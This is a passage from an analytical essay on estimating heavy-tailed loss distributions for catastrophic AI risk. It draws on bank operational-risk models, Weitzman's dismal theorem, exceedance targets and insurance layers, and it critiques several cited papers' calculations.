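The main result is easy to repair. If the loss Z can't be negative, e^(−sZ) lies between 0 and 1 for every positive s, so its average exists for any distribution. The slope of that average at s = 0 is minus the mean of Z. The formula for the shortfall of the analyst who doesn't speculate, (1 − π)λξ, therefore holds if the mean is finite, and the matching result for the variance holds if the variance is finite, even when the moment-generating function doesn't exist.

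The paper's rule for when to stop speculating is harder to fix. Under this rule, the value of another round of speculation depends partly on how much it reduces errors in the estimated variance. If a class has infinite variance, the rule can require subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Capping losses would make the figures finite, but raising the cap from $500 trillion to $5,000 trillion in the three-class example more than triples the variance. The decision to commission another scenario could then depend on the choice of cap. Agencies could avoid this by valuing speculation for the new dangers and precautions it reveals, which the paper also counts as benefits.

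Other work also commonly assumes a finite mean. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), which proposes a system for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as expected harm and assumes that it is finite, without giving a reason. A limit on the possible harm would justify that assumption, but it wouldn't show how large the mean is. A monitoring system needs a usable estimate of the mean to decide whether a risk is within budget.

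### Whether capability thresholds produce heavy tails

Theory might give the shape of the tail, which can't be estimated from data. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers an AI system that jumps from a safe state to a dangerous one when some quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, passes a threshold. Perrier argues that if the quantity varies at random, the chance of a very large loss becomes equivalent to the chance of crossing the threshold, and the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

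Let x be the distance past the threshold. In the paper's main example, a "fold" from the mathematics of sudden change, the system's new state is proportional to the square root of x. If the loss is proportional to that state, then

P(loss > y) = P(x > C × y²), for some constant C.

To double the loss, the system has to go four times as far past the threshold, so the loss has a thinner tail than x. If x has a Pareto tail with index 1.5, the loss has an index of 3 and a finite variance. If x is exponential, the loss has a tail thinner than exponential. In this example, any heavy tail in the loss comes from x, not from the threshold.

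The theorem also assumes that the extra distance needed for a loss above y shrinks to zero as y grows, but in the fold example that distance grows with y. If it shrank to zero in the theorem's formula, the chance of a loss above y would stay close to the chance of crossing the threshold even for enormous y, instead of falling towards zero as it must for an ordinary loss distribution.

A threshold can create a heavy tail if the damage grows without limit close to it. Suppose the loss is 1/x, where x is the distance past the threshold and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Chen and Wang use this reciprocal, which has a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean, as an example. Perrier allows for damage that behaves this way, but it would be strange for an AI system, because a system that had barely crossed the threshold would do more harm than one far beyond it.

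Cascades are a more natural case. If each event triggers m others on average, and m is below 1, the expected size of a cascade is 1/(1 − m). An analyst who knows only that m lies between 0 and 1, and treats every value as equally likely, gets an infinite expected size. Something eventually halts a real cascade, so the tail would be heavy only up to some limit.

Perrier advises keeping the system well below the threshold. If large losses can happen only beyond the threshold, this would work even if nobody knew the loss distribution, because the chance of a large loss can't exceed the chance of crossing the threshold. But someone would have to know which quantity to watch and where its threshold lies, and Perrier leaves open what the quantity represents.

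### Losses that change while people measure them

A loss distribution may also change before anyone can estimate it. Carpenter and colleagues link this to the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event on record is the worst possible. They suggest the largest AI losses could keep growing, or that very bad events short of the worst could become more common as attackers learn.

New record losses occur even when the distribution of losses stays the same. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, a loss that breaks the record is on average three times as large as the old record. With α = 1.1, it is 11 times as large. A new record is therefore weak evidence that the world has become more dangerous, although someone who had treated the old record as a limit might conclude that it has.

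Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nevertheless see signs that the tail of AI losses is thickening. In 2022, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies. The report also cites models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

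Part of this rise would happen even if the distribution stayed the same, because more incidents mean more chances of a large loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. That fourfold increase would make the typical largest loss about 2.5 times as large if α = 1.5. The rise from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far greater, but these are prominent cases, not a complete record. New capabilities are stronger evidence that the distribution is changing, because a model that can break into widely used software makes possible kinds of damage that an earlier model could not have caused.

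The same report finds that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period, though it describes the data as noisy. Frequency and severity can therefore move in opposite directions. An insurer who saw only the falling incident rate might lower prices while the largest losses were growing.

If the mean loss doubles every year, the average of a record with equal numbers of losses from each of the past four years is 47% of the latest year's mean and 23% of the following year's. Adding older years makes the estimate worse. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, losses from three years ago came from systems that could handle tasks only 1/512 as long as those today's systems can handle.

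When losses are heavy-tailed, an analyst needs a long record to capture the rare events that account for most of the mean loss, but a short one to describe current systems. If the technology is changing fast, there may be no length of record that does both. Forecasts based on tests of new models can be more up to date than claims data, but they reintroduce uncertainty about parameters.

### Classes without a settled loss distribution

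Even perfect records would not give a single mean loss for a class that people define differently. Military escalation, for example, might or might not include a hacked drone that never fires. Suppose 99 drone hackings are harmless for every one that causes $100 billion of damage. The mean loss is then $100 billion if only the damaging ones count and $1 billion if they all do.

Both definitions can still give the same expected yearly harm. Suppose damaging hijackings happen 0.01 times a year with a mean loss of $100 billion, and hijackings of all kinds happen once a year with a mean loss of $1 billion. Frequency times mean loss is then $1 billion a year under either definition. In the compound Poisson model, the variance of the yearly loss is also the same. The error arises when an analyst combines one specialist's frequency for all hijackings with another's mean loss for damaging ones, which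 gives $100 billion a year.

Harmless incidents are easy to handle because they add nothing to the total. Analysts may find it harder to agree on whether a war belongs in the class if an AI system gave a general bad advice but the general might have acted the same way without it. Analysts who disagree about that could get different means from the same data and statistical model. To avoid this, they would have to write down which cases count before asking for any estimates, and give the same definition to the experts estimating frequency and those estimating losses.

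## Borrowing loss distributions from older hazards

An analyst with no AI losses to study can borrow the loss distribution of a hazard that seems similar, such as natural pandemics for engineered pathogens or past hacks for AI-run cyberattacks. A borrowed distribution at least describes losses that have happened, whereas no evidence about AI catastrophes points to the exponential distribution that Carpenter and colleagues use as their simplest case. The analyst still has to judge whether the older hazard resembles the new one in its rare, very large losses, which can account for most of the mean.

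### Lookalike distributions

Perrier (2025) calls these substitutes lookalike distributions in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. The paper is about companies that hand part of a process to AI, a much smaller problem than catastrophe, but an analyst of catastrophes would borrow distributions in the same way.

The match starts from the task. If a warehouse replaces human pickers with AI-driven robots, the analyst looks up the distribution that earlier studies used for picking times with people or older machines. Perrier gives two ways to adapt it. One keeps the old distribution for most cases and adds a small chance ε of a drastic failure, with a heavy-tailed distribution of its own:

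P(time ≤ t) = (1 − ε) × P(ordinary time ≤ t) + ε × P(failure time ≤ t).

Experts choose ε and how heavy the tail is. In the other method, analysts copy the older hazard's distribution, refit its parameters as AI data arrive, and replace it if a statistical test shows that it fits poorly.

Neither method checks the match before there are AI data, and the later test can easily miss catastrophic losses, which matter most. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of those Perrier suggests, measures the largest gap between two cumulative probability curves. If AI adds a 2% chance of disaster, the gap is at most 0.02, which is below the test's usual cut-off until the record has about 4,600 observations. Although a warehouse might collect that many in a week, no record of catastrophes will ever be that long.

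Perrier tried the method on an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods and delivers them. The procedure has six steps: divide the process into stages, give each stage a distribution for work without AI, substitute a lookalike distribution wherever AI takes over, link the stages, simulate many runs, and compare the results with no AI, some AI and full AI. Perrier linked the stages in two ways, using a copula, which is a formula that makes high values in different stages tend to occur together, and a Markov chain, which moves the process at random between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure.

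| Link between stages | Use of AI | Mean | Level that 95% of runs stay below | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Picking only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula | All stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Picking only | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | All stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

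With the copula, full use of AI lowers the 95% level by more than a quarter but raises the average of the worst 5% by a quarter. A manager who looked only at the 95% level would think the business had become safer.

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean but makes the tail heavier. The table supports this only partly, because AI raises the mean in the Markov version, and AI picking improves every figure in the copula version. Perrier also assumed the heavier tails, by putting the rare disasters into the AI distributions before running the simulation.

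Some of the inputs are wrong as well. In the copula version, the mean of 13 without AI is the average picking time of 10 plus the average delivery time of 3. The sum must therefore include the forecast errors, which are percentages that average zero, with their signs, so an error of −30% cancels 30 units of delay. Perrier also describes the AI forecaster's rare errors as large, but with the stated parameters they average 3.7, less than half the size of its ordinary errors. In an appendix, Perrier suggests asking a language model for made-up observations and fitting the lookalike to those. The sample request includes the statement that the forecaster "occasionally produces large outliers", so a heavy tail in the answers would not be evidence of a real one.

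### Fitting a tail above a threshold

If the older hazard has a long record, an analyst can estimate its tail from data. The standard method ignores small losses and uses only those above a high threshold u. For nearly all common distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Z > z, given that Z > u) = [1 + ξ(z − u) / β]^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and the shape ξ is 1 divided by the tail index α. The mean is therefore infinite if ξ is 1 or more, and the variance is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more. Multiplying the formula by the share of losses above u gives the chance that any one loss exceeds z.

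Suppose an analyst has 1,000 losses, of which 50 exceed $10 million, and estimates β = $8 million and ξ = 0.7 from those 50. The chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion is then 0.05 × [1 + 0.7 × 990/8]^(−1/0.7), or about 1 in 12,000. Analysts fit a formula because the record could be far too short to contain such a loss.

Setting the threshold too low brings in ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, but setting it too high leaves few losses to fit. Cirillo and Taleb's *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (2016) finds that using the top 5% of losses works fairly well. Analysts also plot the average amount by which losses exceed each possible threshold. For a generalized Pareto tail with a finite mean, this plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the analyst can start the fit where the plot becomes straight. The estimate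 of ξ should stay about the same if the threshold is raised further. If it keeps changing, the threshold was probably too low.

Even with a good threshold, ξ is hard to estimate precisely. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. In the example it is 1.7/√50 = 0.24, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.23 to 1.17. The mean and variance are both finite at the lower end of that interval and both infinite at the upper end. With β unchanged, the chance of a loss above $1 billion is about 1 in 49 million at the lower end and 1 in 1,400 at the upper end. Both figures also assume that the pattern among losses of tens of millions continues to a billion, which can't be confirmed from the data.

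### Tails that researchers have measured

Mostly Optimal, a blog on insurance mathematics, collects published tail indices for several hazards. Its figure for cyber losses of all types comes from Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2025), who used two estimators. The Hill estimator sets 1/α equal to the average of log(Z/u) over losses Z above the threshold u, and the other compares the logarithms of losses with the logarithms of their ranks. The cyclone figure comes from Conte and Kelly (2018), who applied two tests to damage from US tropical cyclones and rejected thin tails at the 95% level.

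| Hazard | Tail index α | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses, all types | Below 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Cyber losses in dollars, by industry | 0.1–0.3 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Identities exposed per data breach | 0.7 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Marine liability claims | 0.9–1.25 | Uncertain | Infinite |
| US tropical cyclone damage | 1–2 | Finite | Infinite |
| Danish fire claims | About 1.4 | Finite | Infinite |

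In separate studies of war deaths and pandemic deaths, Cirillo and Taleb also found tails so heavy that the mean looks infinite until the analyst caps deaths at the world's population.

On these figures, every hazard has infinite variance, and an analyst who borrowed the index for cyber losses would get an infinite total. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, and found a finite mean. Whether the total is finite can therefore depend on which data set the analyst uses for the same hazard.

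Differences in reporting could explain part of the disagreement. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded in a database, the chance of being recorded grows in proportion to Z^0.3, and the recorded losses have a tail index 0.3 lower than the true one. A hazard with an index of 1.2 would then appear to have an index of 0.9, and its finite mean would look infinite. The distortion ends above the size at which nearly every loss is recorded, so analysts should examine the largest losses separately.

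The lowest estimates of α can't hold far beyond the data. If α were 0.2 for all losses above $1 million, one in 16 of them would exceed $1 trillion. Nothing like that has happened, so either the estimates are too low or the tail becomes thinner well before that point.

Cirillo and Taleb show that bounded losses can easily be mistaken for unbounded ones. They simulated 1,000 losses between 100 and 100 million from a truncated Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8 and a true mean of 5,940. An ordinary Pareto fit gave an index of 0.81, which implies an infinite mean, while the sample average was only 3,516. With the known upper limit, the method they later applied to pandemics gave an estimate of 5,922, very close to the true mean. However, the simulated losses followed the same pattern all the way to the limit, and real losses might not.

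### The banks' 56 cells

Banks tried most of this procedure from the 2000s onwards, with far better data than analysts of AI risk have. The Basel II rules allowed a bank to use its own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses. The standard grid divided these losses into 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven event types. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* describes a method in which the bank modelled the frequency and severity of losses in each cell and had to hold enough capital to cover all but the worst year in a thousand.

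Few cells had enough data for this. Brechmann, Czado and Paterlini (2013) list scarce data, many zeros in some cells and short records with extreme tails among the main problems. Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004) used a survey in which 89 banks reported more than 47,000 losses. That averages about 530 losses per bank, or about nine in each of a bank's cells.

Moscadelli pooled the banks' data and fitted generalized Pareto tails to the eight business lines. Cirillo and Taleb report that the estimated tail index was below 1 for six of them, with a minimum of 0.72, and that the variance was infinite for all eight. The evidence for an infinite mean was statistically significant for three lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. Even with pooled data, the estimates were imprecise. The index for asset management was 1.18, estimated from 107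 losses above the threshold, and the standard error formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.

Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) pointed out in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* that if the fitted loss distribution for one business line has an infinite mean, so does the distribution of the bank's total loss. A single loss can then be large enough to use up all the bank's capital, which they called the "one loss causes ruin" problem.

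An invented example shows how one cell can account for most of the capital a bank needs. Each of the bank's 56 cells averages one loss a year above €1 million. In 55 of them, losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, and the bank needs about €350 million to cover their combined losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. In the last cell, α is 0.8. The chance of a yearly loss above x million is roughly x^(−0.8), which falls to 0.001 at €5.6 billion. The bank needs about 16 times as much capital for that cell as for the other 55 combined. If the estimate of α in that cell drops to 0.7, the figure rises to €19 billion, and if the estimate rises to 1, the figure falls to €1 billion.

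Diversification also stops reducing the capital the bank needs. If all 56 cells were independent and had α = 0.8, the bank would need about 2.7 times the sum of the capital for the separate cells, because the chance that at least one of them has a ruinous loss grows faster than the benefit of pooling. Adding up bad-year losses, which is normally cautious, would therefore understate the capital needed. Chen and Wang review other standard results in finance and insurance that fail when the mean is infinite.

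Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, found that in practice small changes in the data dramatically changed the models' results. But Cirillo and Taleb regard estimates of the tail index as quite robust unless the largest losses change. Both can be right, because a small change in the index can make a very large difference to the capital estimate.

Some researchers tried to rescue the models. Embrechts's slides, *Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, contrast Moscadelli's fits with a 2006 paper by Dutta and Perry, who argued that fitting tails above a threshold fails and proposed a more flexible distribution. One of their criteria for a reasonable distribution was that it give realistic capital estimates. It makes sense to reject an estimate larger than the bank itself, but a model chosen because its answer looks realistic can't be evidence that the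 risk is moderate.

Cirillo and Taleb proposed keeping the heavy tail but capping losses at a bank's total value. For corporate finance, halving the cap from 100 billion to 50 billion lowered the average loss in the worst 1% of cases by only 13%. But they point out that the cap covers only the bank's own losses, not any harm that spreads through the rest of the financial system.

In March 2016, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, proposed abolishing the internal models. It said they were unduly complex and had produced excessive variation between banks and too little capital at some of them. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that they had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. These stated reasons don't mention infinite means, so the end of the approach can't be attributed to that statistical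 problem alone. Powers argues that regulators and practitioners avoid discussing infinite-mean losses out of a political fear, like the fear of a dreaded disease.

The committee published final rules in December 2017. According to the banking association ORX, Australia and Canada began applying them in 2023, the EU followed in 2025, and the UK is due to start in January 2027. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a US proposal from March 2026 that would also remove the advanced approaches.

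Under the replacement, a bank calculates an indicator of its size from its accounts and multiplies it by rates of 12% to 18%, with the higher rates applying to larger banks. This doesn't involve estimating a loss distribution. National regulators may adjust the result for the bank's past losses, but several have chosen not to. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority is one of them, and its reasons in *CP16/22* are that the losses are unusually fat-tailed, the data are scarce, and old losses become less informative as businesses change. It also considers that rare, severe events "are generally not good predictors of other unlikely events". If that is true within one bank, an analyst who borrows a loss distribution from a different hazard needs a specific reason to expect a similar tail.

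The Prudential Regulation Authority still estimates losses in its separate reviews of individual banks, using forecasts, past losses, scenarios and judgement. But its *Operational risk* exempts misconduct from preset distributions because the tail of misconduct losses is too hard to estimate. AI has neither the banks' thousands of losses nor an agreed measure of size from which a regulator could calculate a simple charge.

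### When an older hazard is a fair substitute

Borrowing works best when AI changes the cause of a catastrophe but not the physical harm. A hospital without power faces the same problems whether a storm, a human hacker or an AI system brought down the grid. An analyst can therefore use losses from past blackouts, just as insurers in the terrorism data call rely on familiar kinds of damage. The analyst then has to consider how AI changes how often such events occur, how large they are and how many happen at once.

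A change in frequency alone is easiest to handle. If AI makes grid attacks three times as common without changing the mix of attackers or targets, the analyst triples the attack rate λ and keeps the borrowed loss distribution. If AI mainly helps the most capable attackers, the loss distribution changes too, because the mix of attackers has changed.

The effect on the tail depends on whether AI enlarges all losses by the same factor. If every loss triples, the mean triples and the tail index stays the same. With α = 1.5, the chance that an event exceeds a given very large loss becomes about five times as high. But automation might enlarge large attacks by a greater factor than small ones. Suppose an attack that would have hit 10 companies now hits 18, while one that would have hit 1,000 now hits 5,600. Each number has been raised to the power 1.25, which divides the tail index by 1.25. An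 index of 1.2 becomes 0.96, and because that is below 1, the mean is no longer finite. The old records can't show which kind of enlargement to expect, so estimating it requires evidence about AI.

Loss figures that are accurate for single events can be wrong when many events happen at once. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which the same malicious software spread across 150 countries and crippled hospitals, banks and transport companies. Suppose 100 separate attacks a year on power companies cost $50 million each, or $5 billion in total. If all 100 happen on one day and nothing else changes, the expected yearly loss is still $5 billion. But if there are only enough repair crews for 20 companies, and waiting triples the losses of the other 80, the total is $13 billion. A loss distribution borrowed from years in which help was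 available would be wrong for this case.

Borrowing a loss distribution from an older hazard is harder to justify for the tail of the distribution than for ordinary losses. In contrast to a natural pandemic, an attacker with an AI system might choose a pathogen that spreads quickly and resists treatment, and release it in several cities. Records of natural pandemics can still show how deaths rise when hospitals are full, but they give much less guidance on how often an engineered pandemic would be among the worst.

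An analyst may do better to borrow parts of the loss from older hazards than to borrow the whole distribution. Suppose past blackouts cost $40 per customer per day. A cyberattack that cut off 10 million customers would cost $1.2 billion if the outage lasted three days and $12 billion if it lasted 30. The analyst can take the daily cost from past blackouts and ask grid engineers how long repairs would take after an AI-run attack. The 30-day estimate is less reliable because the daily cost would probably rise as water, food and fuel ran short. Still, other specialists can criticise the repair time and the daily cost separately, which they can't do with a borrowed tail index.

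Loss of control over an AI system has no close precedent. Wars have opponents that adapt, pandemics spread, and computer worms copy themselves through networks, but no past event combined these features with an AI system pursuing a goal. In the three-class example, loss of control accounts for most of the expected harm, so borrowing from older hazards helps least with the largest term in the sum.

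## Making decisions when the moments are unknown

Governments and insurers have to decide what to do about loss of control even though no older hazard supplies a loss distribution for it. The economist Martin Weitzman studied the most extreme form of this problem, in which nobody can put a limit on the possible losses. He wrote about climate change, but his short list of other catastrophes that might qualify includes "runaway computer systems."

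### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts with future consumption, C, measured relative to a level of 1 today. The marginal utility of consumption, which is the welfare added by one more unit, is C^(−η), where η again measures how much more a dollar matters to poorer people. The average of C^(−η) over all possible futures shows how much consumption people should give up today to have one more unit later for certain.

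The next step is to work with growth, Y = log C, so that marginal utility becomes e^(−ηY). If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean m and a known standard deviation s, the average is finite:

average marginal utility = e^(−ηm + η²s²/2).

But people don't know s and have to estimate it from n past observations and prior knowledge, which Weitzman measures with a number k. This uncertainty thickens the tails of the prediction for Y, which becomes a Student-t distribution. The probability of a fall of size y now shrinks only in proportion to y^(−(n + k)), while marginal utility grows like e^(ηy). If n + k = 10 and η = 2, a fall of 40 is about 1,000 times less likely than a fall of 20, but marginal utility is more than 10^17 times as high. Average marginal utility is therefore infinite, and no finite amount of data changes that. If η is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is infinite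 too. Taken literally, this means society should give up nearly everything to reduce the danger slightly.

A fall of 20 in Y leaves people with two billionths of what they consume today, so the infinity comes from levels at which everyone would already be dead. Weitzman therefore sets a floor under consumption. He derives it from a number V, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance that civilisation ends, much as the value of a statistical life does for one person. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V), and the share of consumption that society would give up to remove a probability q of the end is

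qV / (1 + qV).

In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5% and V is 1,000, so society would give up 83% of its consumption. It would give up 33% if V were 100, his rough figure for an individual life, and 98% if V were 10,000. Nobody knows the right V for a civilisation. The formal theorem is that average marginal utility grows without limit as V does, however large n and k are.

Weitzman thought the theorem mattered more for some disasters than for others. Astronomers have good records of asteroids (a high n), and natural selection gives some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun wild plants (a high k). He judged climate change to be low on both and considered the other candidates less worrying, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. For loss of control over an AI system, n is zero and k is so far low.

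### Putting a limit on ruin

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects that marginal utility can become very large but not infinite. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T). He compares a fat-tailed Pareto distribution for T with a thin-tailed exponential one, each giving about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, and lets marginal utility stop rising once consumption has fallen to some low level. His formulas with η = 2 give these averages, where 1 is the value without warming:

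| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 3% | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63.1 |

In the first row, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one because it makes moderate warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat or thin is not enough to settle policy. He is right, but the table also supports Weitzman's argument. Moving the cutoff from 9% to 1% raises the fat-tailed average fivefold but hardly changes the thin-tailed one, and no observation could show where the cutoff belongs. Weitzman had expected Pindyck's reply, and wrote that any bound removes the infinity but leaves a large number that depends on the bound.

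Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, makes a similar objection using the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000, but real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention costs too much.

Nordhaus also argues that a fat tail alone isn't enough for the theorem to hold. In his simplified version, the chance that consumption falls below a low level c is proportional to c^α, and the average marginal utility is infinite only if η is large compared with α. To estimate α, he collected data on falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He settled on a value of about 3, which he said would require η to be at least 4, and he considered that too high to be realistic.

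This threshold seems to be one too high. Nordhaus derived it with the exponent of the probability density, which is α − 1, but he estimated α from cumulative probabilities. Average marginal utility is therefore infinite once η reaches α, which is 3 here, while the threshold for welfare itself is 1 + α. His estimate of α for the very largest falls was lower, at about 2.4, though with a wide margin of error. Pindyck gives 1.5 to 4 as the usual range for η, so the historical record doesn't rule the theorem out as clearly as Nordhaus suggests. The record also consists of countries that could still trade with the rest of the world, which wouldn't be possible in a global catastrophe.

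Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out policies. It concerns the expected loss if the danger exists, but a decision depends on how much each option changes that loss. If no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect the choice between policies, however bad they are.

Nordhaus uses a building code to explain the difference between weak and strong "tail dominance". Planners ask how far from a fault houses should stand, first counting only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then adding those that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000, and so on. The recommended distance grows but eventually settles under weak dominance, while under strong dominance, the dismal case, it never settles. Nordhaus found no proven example of strong dominance, but he thought the possibility deserved attention and mentioned "robotic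 enslavement" among the candidates.

Even weak dominance is a problem for a total of expected harm, because the total can still depend mostly on events that nobody has seen. The replies to Weitzman do not refute this part of his argument. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

### Comparisons that hold for any tail

Some choices don't depend on the tail. Suppose a safety measure prevents half of the events in a class, without favouring large or small ones. In the compound Poisson model, a class with event frequency λ contributes λξ to the mean and λ(σ² + ξ²) to the variance, so halving λ halves both contributions. In the three-class example, halving the frequency of loss of control would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion a year and the variance from 210,040 to 110,040.

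If a measure prevented half of all events, regardless of size, an infinite mean or variance would stay infinite, but there would be half as many events above $1 trillion, $100 trillion or any other amount. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should want this measure if it is free. For the same reason, a measure that prevents half of all events is better than an equally expensive one that prevents a third of them.

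How much a safeguard reduces expected loss depends on the size of the attacks it prevents. For example, a chatbot filter that stopped only amateurs, whose attacks do little damage, might halve the frequency of attacks but barely change the expected loss.

Choosing between classes requires some knowledge of how their average losses compare. In the example, halving the frequency of cyber catastrophes prevents 0.025 events a year, while halving the frequency of loss-of-control catastrophes prevents 0.0005. Loss of control is the better target if its average loss is more than 50 times that of a cyber catastrophe. An official who is confident that the ratio is above or below 50 can decide without knowing either average.

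Measures such as backup power can also reduce the damage from each event rather than how often events happen. Halving every loss and halving the frequency have the same effect on a finite mean, but different effects on the tail. With a Pareto tail of index α, halving every loss multiplies the chance of a very large loss by 0.5^α. If α = 1.5, that chance falls by 65%, compared with 50% for halving the frequency. If α = 0.8, it falls by only 43%. Halving the frequency therefore reduces the chance of very large losses more than halving every loss does when α is below 1, which is also when the mean is infinite.

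### Limits on the chance of passing a line

A regulator can set a target for an exceedance probability, such as at most a 1 in 500 chance each year of an event that costs more than $1 trillion. To check whether the target is met, an analyst needs to know how often each class of scenario occurs and what share of its events cost more than $1 trillion, but not how far they exceed that amount.

In the three-class example with exponential losses, events above $1 trillion happen about 0.0027 times a year. Using the earlier Pareto tail (α = 1.5) for loss of control makes the standard deviation infinite but raises this rate only to 0.0028. The example misses the target in both cases, so two analysts can agree on that result even if they disagree about the tail.

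They could not agree if the line were at $100 trillion, because losses above that amount happen about once in 22 million years under the exponential distribution and once in 164,000 years under the Pareto. A line is useful if evidence or engineering can show how often losses would exceed it. The loss thresholds in California's and New York's AI laws are low enough to be candidates, though neither law sets a yearly probability of exceeding them.

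A serious weakness of an exceedance target is that a $1.1 trillion event counts the same as one that costs 50 times more. A company could therefore meet the target with a change that made events rarer but far worse. Setting several thresholds, with a lower permitted probability for each higher one, would partly fix this, but all events above the highest threshold would still count the same.

### Capped layers

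Insurers deal with unknown tails by selling a layer of the loss. A contract might cover the part of a loss between $10 billion and $20 billion. It pays nothing for a smaller loss, and $10 billion for any loss above $20 billion. The average payment per event is the area under the exceedance curve between those two amounts:

average payment = sum of P(Z > z) over all z from $10 billion to $20 billion.

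The average payment per event can't be more than $10 billion × P(Z > $10 billion), whatever the distribution. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 billion. If α = 0.8, the mean loss is infinite, but the average payment is $1.18 billion. If α = 1.2, the mean loss is $6 billion and the average payment is $0.41 billion. The price therefore differs by a factor of only about three, even though one mean is infinite and the other is finite, and a cautious insurer could cover that difference by charging more.

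If a policy has a fixed limit of $10 billion on a single payment and courts enforce it, the mean payment is at most $10 billion. Powers's claim that policy limits do not prevent infinite means therefore can't be right for such a payment. It could be right for an insurer's total payments if the number of claims had an infinite mean and nothing capped their sum, or if courts made the insurer pay more than the contract said. It is also true of the whole loss, which a limit doesn't reduce.

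Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* shows how to limit the total loss. The reinsurer imagines a hidden flaw that could strike 4,000 policies at once, each with a limit of $2 million. No record shows how likely that is, so the insurer can't calculate an expected loss, but the total can't exceed $8 billion. If the insurer sets a lower limit of $100,000 per policy for this kind of event, the maximum falls to $400 million. Gen Re concludes that when probabilities are unknown, contract wording protects an insurer better than price does.

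Large risks are usually insured in layers, with the first insurer paying for small losses and a reinsurer for larger ones. But Cutler and Zeckhauser point out that the reinsurance industry as a whole may lack the capital for a very large catastrophe. Governments have then taken the upper layers. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives three examples: the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear accidents, Britain's Pool Re, set up in 1993 after IRA bombings in London, and the US terrorism insurance programme, whose $100 billion cap also limits what the government can lose. If the loss distribution has an infinite mean, a government that promised to pay everything above the private layers would have an infinite expected loss.

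CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI, but doubts that the nuclear model would transfer directly. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, and an accident at one of them is a single local event. A flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of unconnected companies, with no single regulator to confirm what happened.

Developers could also share insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a narrow legal requirement that would lead a few major developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for catastrophic risks only. He argues that insurance can reduce harm as well as pay for it if the insurer inspects its customers and makes cover conditional on safe practice. But insurance also weakens a customer's reason to be careful, and higher coverage limits weaken it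 more. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, which gives them a motive to check one another. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the risk would then stay inside the company.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

A catastrophe bond transfers a capped layer of losses to investors. They put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets and pays them yearly interest. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money goes towards the damage. They can't lose more than they put in, so their expected loss is finite.

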